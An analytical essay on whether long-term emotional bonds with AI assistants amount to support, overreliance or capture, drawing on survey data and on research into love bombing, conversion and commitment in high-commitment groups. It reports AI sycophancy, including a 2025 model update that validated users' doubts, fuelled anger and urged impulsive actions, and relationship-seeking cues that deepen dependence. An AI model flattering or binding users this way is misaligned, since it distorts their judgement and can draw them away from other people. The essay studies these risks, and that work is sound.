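# Validation, emotional bonding and dependence in long-term relationships with AI assistants

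## What has to be judged: support, dependence and capture

AI assistants are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Some, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose tools, while others, such as Replika and Character.AI, are sold as companions. People confide in both kinds, some for years, and researchers disagree about how this affects them. Some studies report less loneliness and better mood, while others describe emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. Comparing assistants with high-commitment groups, which ask for much of a member's time, money, loyalty or identity, can make the concern about dependence and withdrawal more precise. Such groups have a reputation for drawing people in with affection and praise and then making it hard to leave.

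Ruth, an invented but ordinary user, works in a pharmacy and looks after her mother at weekends. Most evenings at about ten she opens ChatGPT and goes over her day. Tonight she writes about her sister, who has again cancelled a visit to their mother. The assistant replies that her anger makes sense, mentions that her sister also cancelled in March, and asks how Ruth is sleeping. Ruth thanks it and goes to bed. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, one respondent described much the same habit and called the AI "a comforting companion" after a tiring day.

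This transcript could come from two quite different lives. In one, Ruth rings her sister the next morning in a better mood and they settle on a new date. She sees friends on Thursdays, and when she went away for a week she forgot about the assistant until she got back. In the other, she used to ring a friend at ten o'clock but no longer does, because the friend tended to take the sister's side. She has twice resolved to stop the evening chats and lasted two nights. They don't cheer her up much any more, but she dreads an evening without them. Since the transcript is identical in both cases, telling support from capture requires knowing what Ruth did before and after the conversation, and what would happen if she stopped using the assistant.

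### The terms, applied to Ruth

The assistant validates Ruth when it replies that her anger makes sense. Validation means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are right or understandable, whether or not they deserve it. A good friend might do the same. Validation becomes sycophancy when it goes beyond what the facts or a fair outsider would support, for instance if the assistant agrees that the sister is selfish after hearing only Ruth's account. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the word for affirming a user's stance even where it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement, and they test for it with factual questions. A quarrel between sisters can't be checked that way, so the definition here also needs the fair outsider's view. Users seem to notice the difference between validation and sycophancy. Among the Americans in the Imagining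 the Digital Future Center survey, all of whom use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 55% agreed that it validates their feelings and 35% said that it at times agrees with them too much.

An assistant can seek a relationship with a user without flattering her. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) define relationship-seeking to include both human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and bond-building behaviours, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. An assistant that said "I was hoping you'd come back tonight" would be relationship-seeking even if all its judgements about the sister were fair.

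The remaining terms describe Ruth's side of the exchange. Emotional reliance means turning to an assistant for comfort or help managing feelings, and both versions of Ruth do that. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of risks in AI companionship, treats such reliance as harmless in itself and calls it emotional overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. The second Ruth's failed attempts to stop would count, and so would letting the assistant decide whether she should speak to her sister again.

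Capture occurs when a bond persists because leaving has become hard or alternatives have disappeared, rather than because it still does the person good. Overreliance and capture will often occur together, but either can occur alone. Someone may use an assistant compulsively through a bad month and then gradually stop without difficulty. Someone else may spend only ten minutes a night on it and get little from it, but continue because they have nobody left to call.

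### Why frequency and affection do not settle it

Ruth's nightly habit is weak evidence against her, since plenty of people ring their mother every night. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on AI-assisted decisions has a fairly clear threshold for overreliance: the person accepted an output that was wrong. There is no such threshold for comfort, and setting a limit by quantity would require somebody to decide how much emotional support is too much, so they look at the character of the reliance instead.

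Affection is no better as a test, because people miss good things too. In the American survey, 31% of these users considered their chatbot a friend. Asked to imagine losing their personal conversations with AI, 24% expected to miss them a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, which announced the results, also reports that 37% would feel a personal loss. Only 11% said they would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, while 59% preferred friends and family, so for most of this group the attachment coexists with a preference for people.

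Attachment that grows over time is also ambiguous. Kirk and colleagues note that in lasting human relationships the early excitement fades while a healthy attachment deepens. They borrow psychology's distinction between liking, the pleasure an activity gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but a person can go on wanting something that pleases her less and less, which is roughly the second Ruth's condition. Fading pleasure is therefore a reason to look more closely, though it could equally be the ordinary course of a friendship.

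Even exclusive reliance is hard to judge without knowing how it came about. One respondent in the American survey, whose ill health had removed the alternatives, wrote that "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs". If the conversations do this person good, the bond is not capture as defined above, although losing the assistant would be very hard.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, a month-long study of 22 adults who talked with a companion chatbot, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) propose asking whether the interaction reliably leaves the person with more clarity, choice and confidence. This is a better question than how often the person uses the chatbot. Confidence seems the weakest measure, because flattery also produces it, and roughly three quarters of the American users said they often or sometimes felt confident after talking to AI. Choice is a better test, since the first Ruth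 still has her sister and her Thursday to turn to. Users seem to have trouble answering such questions alone, since 20% of those in the American survey had asked an AI to help them assess whether their AI use was healthy or dependent, though a sycophantic assistant is a poor judge of this.

### Why assistants tend to please

OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but one of its models became sycophantic. A standard stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, explains much of this. People compare pairs of replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate any reply. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that replies with high predicted ratings become more likely.

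Shapira and colleagues worked out when this procedure increases agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose that before this stage the assistant agrees with the false belief in a share p of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Let Δ be the average reward of the agreeing replies minus the average reward of the correcting ones, and let β stand for how hard training pushes towards high reward. For a gentle push, their result comes to

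change in the share of agreeing replies ≈ β × p(1 − p) × Δ.

With made-up values of p = 0.5, Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, agreement rises by about five percentage points. If the assistant already corrects the error 98 times in 100, the same push adds less than half a point. So the direction of the change depends on whether agreement is rewarded more than correction, and its size depends partly on how evenly the assistant was initially split between the two. Under a strong push, the average rewards become unreliable as a guide because a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can dominate the result.

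The gap comes from the raters. They may prefer a reply that feels supportive or saves face, or they may share the user's mistake and reward a reply that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply creates this situation, since Ruth would be using it to rate a judgement on her own quarrel.

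To see how common the gap is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they then had a model draft several replies and keep the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training therefore favoured the correction on most of the questions. The experiment can't establish whether the pull towards agreement is stronger in private matters, as one might expect where no fact stands in the way, because it used only factual questions.

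In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which by the company's account weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days. The company also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

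Better ratings would solve only part of the problem, because each rating records how a reply felt at one moment. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train models for approval in brief, isolated interactions and then deploy them for sustained use. Safety tests have a similar limitation. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a single supportive reply may be appropriate while a long run of replies that encourage withdrawal from other people is harmful, and a test that scores replies one at a time will miss that pattern.

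Memory complicates this further. Many assistants store facts about the user, which is how Ruth's could bring up the cancelled visit in March. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, but the profiles had no such effect in Llama 4 Scout, and information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models moved towards the user's view over ten turns of persistent objection, and moved further when the objections drew heavily on the user's own experience. OpenAI said that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory may matter less than repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought advice from language models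 daily for five days, and several of the observed changes came mainly from repeated exposure, whether or not the model had information about the person.

Repetition is easy because the assistant is available at any hour. A friend gets tired or has a bad day, and these limits sometimes push Ruth towards other people. The company that runs the assistant gains from return visits, so it has little commercial reason to add such limits. It is difficult to establish from outside how far this interest shapes the product, but OpenAI does list usage patterns among the measures it examined when testing new versions on users. Such measures can't distinguish the first Ruth from the second.

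### How many people this concerns

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial of conversations with AI and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% had used general-purpose assistants and only 5% had used apps designed for companionship. Focusing only on companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

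American figures look lower when the question is narrower. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts the share for companionship at 4%. In Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 20% of adults under 30 reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found a higher share in May 2026, 27% of adult internet users, but it counted people who chat with AI to amuse themselves as companion users. About half of the relationships in that survey had lasted one to two years, and 17% had lasted three years or more.

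*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the largest recent study, a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not determine whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so many of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had a close friend.

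None of these surveys counts captured users, because none asks why the bond persists. Researchers who study high-commitment groups have worked on that question for decades, among people whose devotion also looked much the same from outside whether or not it was doing them good. Establishing whether their answers apply to assistants takes several stages: learning how such groups attract and hold people, deriving from that what an assistant and its users should look like if the comparison is sound, measuring what assistants do, testing by experiment whether their behaviour causes attachment, and following users over months. Without those results, there is no basis for interpreting the markers in a case like Ruth's, meaning the observable signs that capture is more or less probable, or for choosing a response.

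## How affection and praise draw people into high-commitment groups

Much of what researchers know about recruitment by affection comes from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954 and which sent missionaries to the West later that decade. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) describes the church's Western converts as disproportionately young, white, well educated and middle-class. Converts gave up promising careers to raise money in the street, and many married partners whom Moon had chosen and whose language they might not speak. Their baffled parents could explain this only as some form of mind control. Researchers who investigated found a great deal of organised friendliness, but they have disagreed about how much it explains the conversions.

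### Love bombing at the workshops

Recruitment often began with a chat in the street and an invitation to a weekend. The Spectator (1981) printed a reporter's account of one such weekend at Stanton Fitzwarren in England. The hosts showed men and women to separate farmhouses. Everything was bright and clean, and there were pictures of Moon in various places, but nobody said who he was. A Finnish member remembered being in a new place for only a few weeks when another Finn came up in the street, guessed the member's nationality and offered a leaflet. The member was delighted and joined almost at once.

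Barker attended many of these workshops as an observer, in Britain and in California. Sexton (1984), reviewing Barker's book in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, writes that hosts smothered guests with "bogus affection", never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and kept back important facts about the church. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and her hosts in San Francisco gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". At another Californian workshop, Barker recalls, members asked guests to recount their dreams before breakfast and then told them what the dreams really meant.

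Chris Edwards, a recruit whose story The New York Review of Books retells, wrote of the camp at Boonville, California, that he could feel himself "getting high, high from this smiling group". When he phoned home, a member held her ear close to his and listened in. By the fourth week he was teaching newcomers, and barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group he was a full-time member.

American members of the church coined the term "love bombing" for such treatment in the 1970s. Critics later used it to mean a planned show of feigned friendship. Observers could not establish that the friendship was feigned, because a member who believed that the guest's soul was at stake may have meant every compliment. Here, the term means concentrated attention that serves to draw a newcomer in, whether or not it is sincere.

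Barker's 1984 book *The making of a Moonie* discusses love bombing in the same chapter as deception and control of the surroundings. Guests experienced all of these at once, so observers of a workshop could not isolate the effect of the affection. The deception was not trivial, since according to Sexton, 18% of American members said they had not realised they were joining Moon's church until afterwards.

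### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

The sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965) had studied the same church while it was still obscure. *Becoming a World-Saver* disguises the names of the church and its members. They gathered most of their material between early 1962 and mid-1963 by taking part in the group's life and interviewing converts, relatives, workmates and people who had shown an interest but did not join. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on 15. They proposed seven conditions for conversion, each of which reduces the number of people the group could still convert.

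1. Tension. The convert has long felt an acute gap between life as it is and life as it ought to be. Elmer, who saw himself as an intellectual and inventor, had twice failed at college and worked in a plywood factory. Lofland and Stark admit that, to an outsider, such troubles did not look unusually severe.
2. A religious outlook. The convert expects an answer to such troubles from religion, not from psychiatry or politics. One former soldier never settled the matter and moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward.
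3. Seeking. Conventional religion has disappointed the convert, who is looking for something better. One man went to Religious Science in the morning and to a fundamentalist church in the evening.
4. A turning point. The convert meets the group when an old course of life has ended or is about to. Many had recently moved, lost work or left education, and one had just failed his doctoral qualifying examinations.
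5. A bond with a member. The convert grows attached to at least one believer, often while the doctrine still seems far-fetched. Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the movement to America, said of her own conversion in Korea that she could not agree with the message intellectually but felt she had come to life among the group.
6. Outside ties that are absent or neutralised. Nobody outside is close enough, or knows enough, to hold the convert back. One newly married student had begun to believe, but his wife could not. He rushed in before a prayer meeting, announced in tears that he was finished with the group, and went back to her, still thinking the message was probably true.
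7. Intensive interaction. Daily contact with committed members turns a person who professes belief into one who gives the group money, work and time. Five people near a north-western town professed belief for many months, but became full members only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them.

Lofland and Stark held that a person needs the first six to profess belief and the seventh to become an active member. They gave particular weight to friendship, writing that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The friendships they describe, however, bore little resemblance to love bombing. Miss Lee first won over a housewife called Bertha. Two of Bertha's friends followed, then the husband of one of them, and then Elmer, who worked with the husband. Apart from Miss Lee's bond with Bertha, these ties all existed before Miss Lee introduced the doctrine. Lofland and Stark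 also mention quite a few romantic attachments to members that did not lead to conversion.

All their data fitted the seven conditions, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they had derived the conditions from the same converts. They also did not count how many people met all seven conditions and still did not join, which they would have needed to do to show that the conditions together are enough for conversion.

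### Which conditions survived testing

The best-known test, *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980), examined a very different group, the American branch of the Japanese Buddhist movement Nichiren Shoshu. Its members chanted before a sacred scroll and kept their homes and jobs. Snow spent a year and a half among them as a nominal convert, interviewed 15 core members and drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, of which 330 contained enough detail for most of the comparisons.

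Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including the two already described. The others covered groups as different as Hare Krishna, the Mormons and a UFO cult. The table shows their results, and its last column counts only the groups where they recorded a clear yes, leaving out those with mixed or missing evidence.

| Condition | Snow and Phillips, on Nichiren Shoshu | Greil and Rudy, groups out of ten |
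|---|---|---|
| Tension | About three past problems per member, of ordinary kinds | 7 |
| Religious outlook | 22% of members | 6 |
| Seeking | At most 22% of members | 6 |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned an event that might count | 5 |
| Bond with a member | Friends or relatives had recruited 82% | 8 |
| Outside ties absent or neutralised | Members usually kept such ties and sometimes strengthened them | 6 |
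| Intensive interaction | Perhaps the most important factor | 9 |

Evidence that converts were under tension before they joined is weak support for tension as a cause, because many people who never join are troubled too. Snow and Phillips cite a 1957 survey in which roughly 41% of American adults reported marital problems and 75% had problems bringing up their children. Greil and Rudy mention a study in which Catholic Pentecostals reported much tension, but no more than a matched sample of non-members. Converts also reinterpret their past. One young man told members of Nichiren Shoshu, the movement Snow studied, that he had thought himself "pretty cool" before he joined and only discovered through chanting that he had been a total loser. A problem he learned to see from the group cannot explain why he joined it. Reports of turning points are doubtful evidence for the same reason, since members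 tended to use that phrase for a moment of insight after joining, and not for an earlier divorce or lost job.

The disagreement over outside ties reflects differences between the groups. Nichiren Shoshu wanted its members to stay close to family and workmates, whom it regarded as future recruits, and its teaching that people cause their own misfortunes led some members to stop blaming parents or roommates. The early Unification Church, by contrast, was communal and faced public hostility. Across the ten groups, Greil and Rudy found that the loss of outside ties was associated mainly with stigma and with a demand that converts give up their former roles. Friends of a convert to such a group are likely to object, which gives the group a reason to keep them at a distance. Friends who approve can make conversion easier.

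Both pairs of researchers considered affective bonds and intensive interaction essential. In Nichiren Shoshu, members usually took responsibility for the newcomers they had brought in. They visited them at home, answered their questions, coaxed them to meetings and built what the movement called "a warm and close relationship". Members warned one another that newcomers who lost this bond would probably drift away. Snow and Phillips argue that such a bond makes the message more credible and increases the pressure to consider it.

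The evidence doesn't fully support the word "essential." Friends and relatives recruited 82% of the Buddhist sample, but nobody knows how many friends and how many strangers the members approached, so the figure doesn't establish that an invitation from a friend works better than one from a stranger. The claim that the other 18%, whom strangers recruited, formed a bond before converting rests on Snow's own impressions. The testimonies came from a newspaper that the movement used to attract recruits.

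Greil and Rudy's comparison has exceptions too. The Mormon study found that bonds played no important role, and recruits to the UFO cult formed hardly any, partly because the cult discouraged them. Greil and Rudy write that intensive interaction mattered in all ten groups, yet their table records no evidence of it for the Mormons, and they concede that the UFO cult did not encourage much contact between members. They doubt that the Mormon recruits had converted at all, because nobody had shown that their outlook changed. Snow and Phillips raise a similar doubt about the UFO cult, whose recruits already believed much of what it taught.

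Researchers risk circular reasoning if they exclude every case without a bond as not really conversion, because that makes the bond essential by definition. The exclusions are reasonable, though, if the claim is only that people usually need the company of believers they like in order to adopt beliefs that had seemed absurd. People can join a group that already suits their beliefs without liking anyone in it. On this reading, a compliment matters mainly as an opening, and the regular company that follows accounts for most of the change in belief.

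### How many guests joined

None of this shows how often the method succeeds. Finding out requires data on everyone exposed to it, not only those who joined. Barker did this in London by tracking what became of more than 1,000 people who went to residential workshops in or near the city in 1979. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) recounts how she also obtained independent funding and a list of the British membership, and interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more.

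About 90% of the guests did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, gives the same two results. Out of every 1,000 guests, then, about 100 joined and fewer than 50 were still members two years later.

Other writers give more precise figures, which differ slightly. Sexton reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members after two years. In another account, 90% had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week and fewer than 4% were members in 1981. The second set of figures makes sense if about 20 of the 100 joiners dropped out within days. Both accounts are compatible with Barker's own summaries. The safest statement based on those summaries is that about one guest in ten joined and fewer than one in twenty stayed for two years. For those who stayed, 4% is a good approximation,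 but it comes from the secondary accounts.

Barker calls her London results remarkably similar to those of an American study that followed 104 potential converts at around the same time, so London does not seem to have been unusual. Her results also fit the church's small size. She estimates that it probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s, and at most a few hundred in Britain, even though its members spent years recruiting in public.

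### The dispute over "brainwashing"

The idea that such groups "brainwash" their members grew out of research on prisoners of the Chinese communists in the 1950s. People who applied it to Unification workshops, which had no guards, argued that affection, guilt and group pressure could replace physical force. Barker notes that the idea's supporters were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, while sociologists tended to reject it, with exceptions on both sides. It gained much more sympathy after November 1978, when over 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana.

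Whether members had joined freely mattered a great deal. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the group. Robbins's *Constructing cultist mind control* explains that in legal disputes a group could claim freedom of religion, but the claim lost its force if its members had not joined freely.

Barker concluded from her figures that mind control could hardly explain membership, since nine in ten guests did not join and most of those who did later left. Other sociologists added that many comparable movements grew slowly and lost members fast. They took these low numbers, along with evidence that many recruits had already been looking for a similar group, as a sign that people had chosen to join.

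Critics of this reading reply that no serious defender of the idea expected it to work on everyone, and that a method can be effective even if it fails with most people. They also think the recruitment rate was high. In their comparison, only about 1% of those who attended Billy Graham's mass revival meetings came forward at his call to commit themselves, and those people then went home to their families and jobs. Nearly 4% of Barker's guests became full-time members of an unpopular church after what the critics describe as a single overnight programme.

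The low recruitment rate does refute the claim, which had frightened parents, that the techniques were almost irresistible and their effects almost irreversible. But it cannot show that the people who joined did so freely. A method might fail on 96 of 100 guests and still overpower the other four, and those who had not been told which church it was were in a poor position to choose it. The critics' argument also has a weakness, because they define mind control by the conditions a group creates rather than by the results, so no recruitment rate, however low, could count against their claim.

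The comparison with revival meetings proves little, because the two percentages are based on groups selected in different ways. Barker's guests had already agreed to spend a weekend with strangers. If, hypothetically, members had approached 50 people in the street for each one who came, 4% of the guests would be less than 0.1% of the people approached. A revival crowd is also selected, but probably in a different way, since many of those present already share the preacher's faith and have no need to come forward.

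The outcomes also differ. Coming forward takes a few minutes, whereas the 4% were still working for the church two years later. This favours the critics in one respect, as full-time membership is a far greater commitment. But the 4% figure cannot measure the effect of one short event, because it also reflects whatever kept these people in the church during two years in the company of other members.

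Neither side could say how many similar people would have joined without the treatment. Barker had a control group, but she used it to compare members' backgrounds and character with those of other young people. Measuring the effect of love bombing would have required randomly assigning willing guests to the usual workshop or to one with the same lectures but only ordinary politeness. That experiment would be much easier to run with a chatbot than with a church. If 4% had stayed after each workshop, the affection would have had no effect on recruitment. If 4% had stayed after the usual workshop and 1% after the polite one, the affection would have accounted for three-quarters of the usual workshop's recruits, even though 96% of its guests left.

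The two sides also relied on different witnesses. Barker points out that those who favoured the brainwashing explanation relied mainly on former members, especially those removed by deprogrammers, who gave much harsher accounts than people who had left on their own. Many of the parents who organised against the church had lost children to Boonville, which may have been extreme even by the church's standards. Some British members regarded their American counterparts as fanatics. A parent who generalised from Boonville and a sociologist who generalised from London could both have described accurately what they saw.

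The two sides disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. The critics granted that a workshop affects some people and not others, depending on their character and situation. Barker thought from the start that neither total control nor completely free choice was likely to be the whole answer, and Sexton quotes her final view that the truth lies "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole". Her figures support that judgement over the idea of an irresistible technique, but because the comparison is missing, they can't be used to measure how strongly the affection influenced people.

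Nearly every guest received the attention but few joined, so the differences between guests matter a great deal. Barker did not find members measurably less sane or less educated than others, or especially suggestible. When asked about their ideals when they met the church, members tended to say they had wanted "something" but had not known what, and this answer set them apart more than any other. The church's teaching may have supplied it for some of them. Barker believes that its religious content attracted a considerable number of recruits and that outsiders often ignored this, which is a reason not to attribute every conversion to affection.

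Greil and Rudy also report that, in the psychiatrist Marc Galanter's American research on workshops, people who joined had a stronger need for close company than those who attended but stayed out. People who considered joining but did not had more ties outside the church than those who joined.

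## What keeps members in once they have joined

Most of the guests who joined the Unification Church after a London workshop left within two years. Those who left had received the same welcome as those who stayed, so the welcome alone can't explain why some stayed. Attracting people and keeping them are different processes, and a group may be good at only one. A warm weekend may persuade a stranger to come back, but two years later that person may work for the group, know hardly anyone outside it and have no flat to return to, which can make leaving hard even after the warmth has gone.

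Even some researchers who believe in brainwashing think it happens after recruitment. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, Kent and Lindquist discuss the sociologist Janja Lalich, who spent years in the Democratic Workers Party, which they describe as a political cult. Lalich thinks that groups do not usually apply the most intense pressure while introducing themselves to newcomers.

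Retention is also the better model for capture, because capture concerns why a bond persists. A person who joined because of flattery may stay because the life suits them, while another who joined for good reasons may find five years later that they would lose too much by leaving. Telling them apart requires knowing what each has given up since joining and whom they still know outside the group.

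### Kanter's six mechanisms

In *Commitment and Social Organization*, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1968) studied how nineteenth-century American communes kept their members. She distinguished three kinds of commitment: staying in the group, feeling close to other members and accepting the group's rules. For each, she described one process that detaches people from their other options and one that attaches them to the group.

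Sacrifice and investment encourage members to stay. Sacrifice means giving something up in order to belong, and many communes asked their members to give up alcohol, tobacco, meat or sex. Kanter reasoned that people come to value what they have sacrificed a lot for, since otherwise they would have to admit that they had made the sacrifice for nothing. Investment means committing resources to the group. Someone who signs over a farm on joining, and cannot get it back, can benefit from it only by staying.

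Renunciation and communion bring members closer together. Renunciation means giving up relationships that compete with the group. In the long-lived communes, the average member went outside the community less than once a year. Communion is the shared life that replaces those relationships, including rituals, daily meetings and taking turns at unpleasant jobs.

Mortification and transcendence make members willing to obey. Mortification wears down a person's confidence in their own judgement. At Oneida, a commune in New York State, members listened while others listed their faults. Transcendence gives the group's demands a higher meaning. The Shakers were celibate because their founder, Ann Lee, taught that sex was the root of human sin, so abstinence was part of their salvation as well as a rule.

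### Long-lived and short-lived communes

Kanter compared nine communes that had lasted at least 25 years with 21 that had not. Of the long-lived communes, 57% had a special term for outsiders, while none of the short-lived ones did. In 63% of the long-lived communes, members spent more than two-thirds of the day with the group, compared with 23% of the others. All the long-lived communes held regular group meetings.

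These differences are large, but they are based on very few communes. Only nine were long-lived, and Kanter lacked information on some of them, so 57% must mean four out of seven and 63% five out of eight.

*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) collects the main objections to Kanter's study. Andelson pointed out that Kanter counted a commune's mechanisms without measuring how strong each was, and that she counted a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. A commune that survived for 80 years had more time to try celibacy, so some of the mechanisms could be a result of a commune's long life. Hall re-examined Kanter's data and found that a common ethnic background and belief in otherworldly powers were both associated with commitment. Many long-lived communes began as a single religious sect that had emigrated together from one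 part of Europe. Their members might well have had their own language and a word for outsiders without having adopted either to strengthen commitment.

The comparison is also between communes, not individual members. A commune can last a century while its members come and go, provided that new recruits replace them. A long-lived commune was also not necessarily good for the people in it. Rubin and colleagues therefore propose judging communities by how well their members think they work. They surveyed more than 1,400 existing communities and received 215 usable responses, usually one per community. How a community made decisions mattered more than any other factor they tested. This result partly follows from their measure of success, which consisted of 13 ratings of the decision-making process. Their objection to Kanter's 25-year threshold still stands, because the threshold cannot distinguish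 communes that people loved from those they could not afford to leave.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied a larger sample, using records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed. The demanding requirements included wearing uniform clothing, abstaining from alcohol, handing over possessions and limiting contact with outsiders. Communes that demanded more lasted longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

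Sosis and Bressler were testing a different explanation from Kanter's. In their theory, a demanding requirement is a signal of commitment that is hard to fake, so it keeps out people who would enjoy the communal meals but avoid the work. The requirement would then help the commune by changing who belongs to it, even if meeting it did nothing to bind members to the group. Both explanations predict the same pattern in the records.

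In 1959 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills randomly assigned women students to an embarrassing initiation, a mild one or none before they listened to a deliberately dull recorded discussion by the group they were joining. Women who had gone through the embarrassing initiation rated the discussion and the group more highly than the others did. Making a sacrifice to join a group can therefore make a person like it more, although the experiment didn't test whether this effect lasts through years of membership.

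The secular communes are a problem for any simple version of Kanter's theory, because their members made sacrifices too. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer an explanation. Members of a religious commune expect their greatest reward after death, so a bad year on the farm does not disprove that promise. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now, and they can compare what they get with life outside. If this is right, sacrifice works best at keeping members when everyday disappointments cannot disprove their reason for making it.

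### Exit costs

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki focused on the member who is thinking of leaving rather than on the group. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) is the second half of a defence of the concept of brainwashing, by which he means a way of influencing people who have already joined. He denies that it destroys free will. Zablocki (2005) restates the theory as a chain of twelve hypotheses.

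The chain begins with a group that is attractive and easy to join. Zablocki does not try to explain recruitment and assumes that there are always enough interested people. Some members then go through a painful re-education. The group teaches them to associate their old convictions with guilt or confusion, and it weakens their earlier relationships, so they need new ones. They start to imitate other members and rely on them for comfort. In the last phase they come to feel that the new beliefs are their own, and they often feel reborn.

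Through re-education, members lose the habit of questioning what the leader teaches, and their self-esteem comes to depend on belonging to the group. Zablocki calls this dependence relational enmeshment. An observer could recognise it by a high ratio of ties inside the group to ties outside it, and by members' reluctance to loosen any tie within the group.

Both changes raise the member's exit costs, meaning what the member expects to suffer by leaving. When leaving seems unbearable, it is easier to comply with almost any demand. Leaders then need less effort to watch members, and Zablocki predicts that groups will use the process only where it saves more effort than re-education takes.

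Zablocki proposes to measure exit costs by the size of the bribe it would take to make a member leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million. If a member's price rises from one year to the next, their exit costs have risen too. Zablocki concedes that this is hard in practice because most of the costs are emotional or spiritual. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, an article on the academic dispute, mentions some that are more tangible: shunning, veiled threats and the loss of property or parental rights.

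One study of departures fits the theory fairly well. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton describes research by Stark and Bainbridge on a group that expected the world to end soon. The share of members who left was 14% among close relatives of the leaders, 25% among those related only to the leaders' relatives (for instance by marriage), and two-thirds among those with no relatives in the group. Members with family in the group would have had more to lose by leaving. But the leaders' relatives may also have been firmer believers or had a better life in the group, and the percentages don't show how much each factor mattered.

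Social consequences can keep people attending even ordinary institutions. Everton reports an argument about Black churches in the rural American South, which long provided much of the community's social life, education and mutual aid. According to this argument, staying away could damage a person's standing, so reluctant people would attend just often enough to protect it. In a 1979–80 survey, 41% of Black respondents in the rural South went to church a few times a month, compared with 21% outside the South. This fits the argument, though other researchers have disputed the interpretation.

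### A worked example

Daniel, an invented member, joins a communal group at 24. The made-up figures below show how good he expects the coming year to be, on a single scale, and how much leaving would lower that.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life inside the group | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Life outside, if leaving cost nothing | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost of leaving | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Life outside, minus that cost | 5 | 2 | −2 |
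| Advantage of staying | 3 | 3 | 5 |

In the first year Daniel is happy, and he would stay even if he could leave without losing anything. By the third year he has handed over his savings and lost touch with most of his friends. Life outside would now be slightly better for him, but he would lose more by leaving than he would gain. By the sixth year he has married a member who would not leave with him. His satisfaction has fallen from 8 to 3, but staying now has a bigger advantage over leaving than it had when he was happy.

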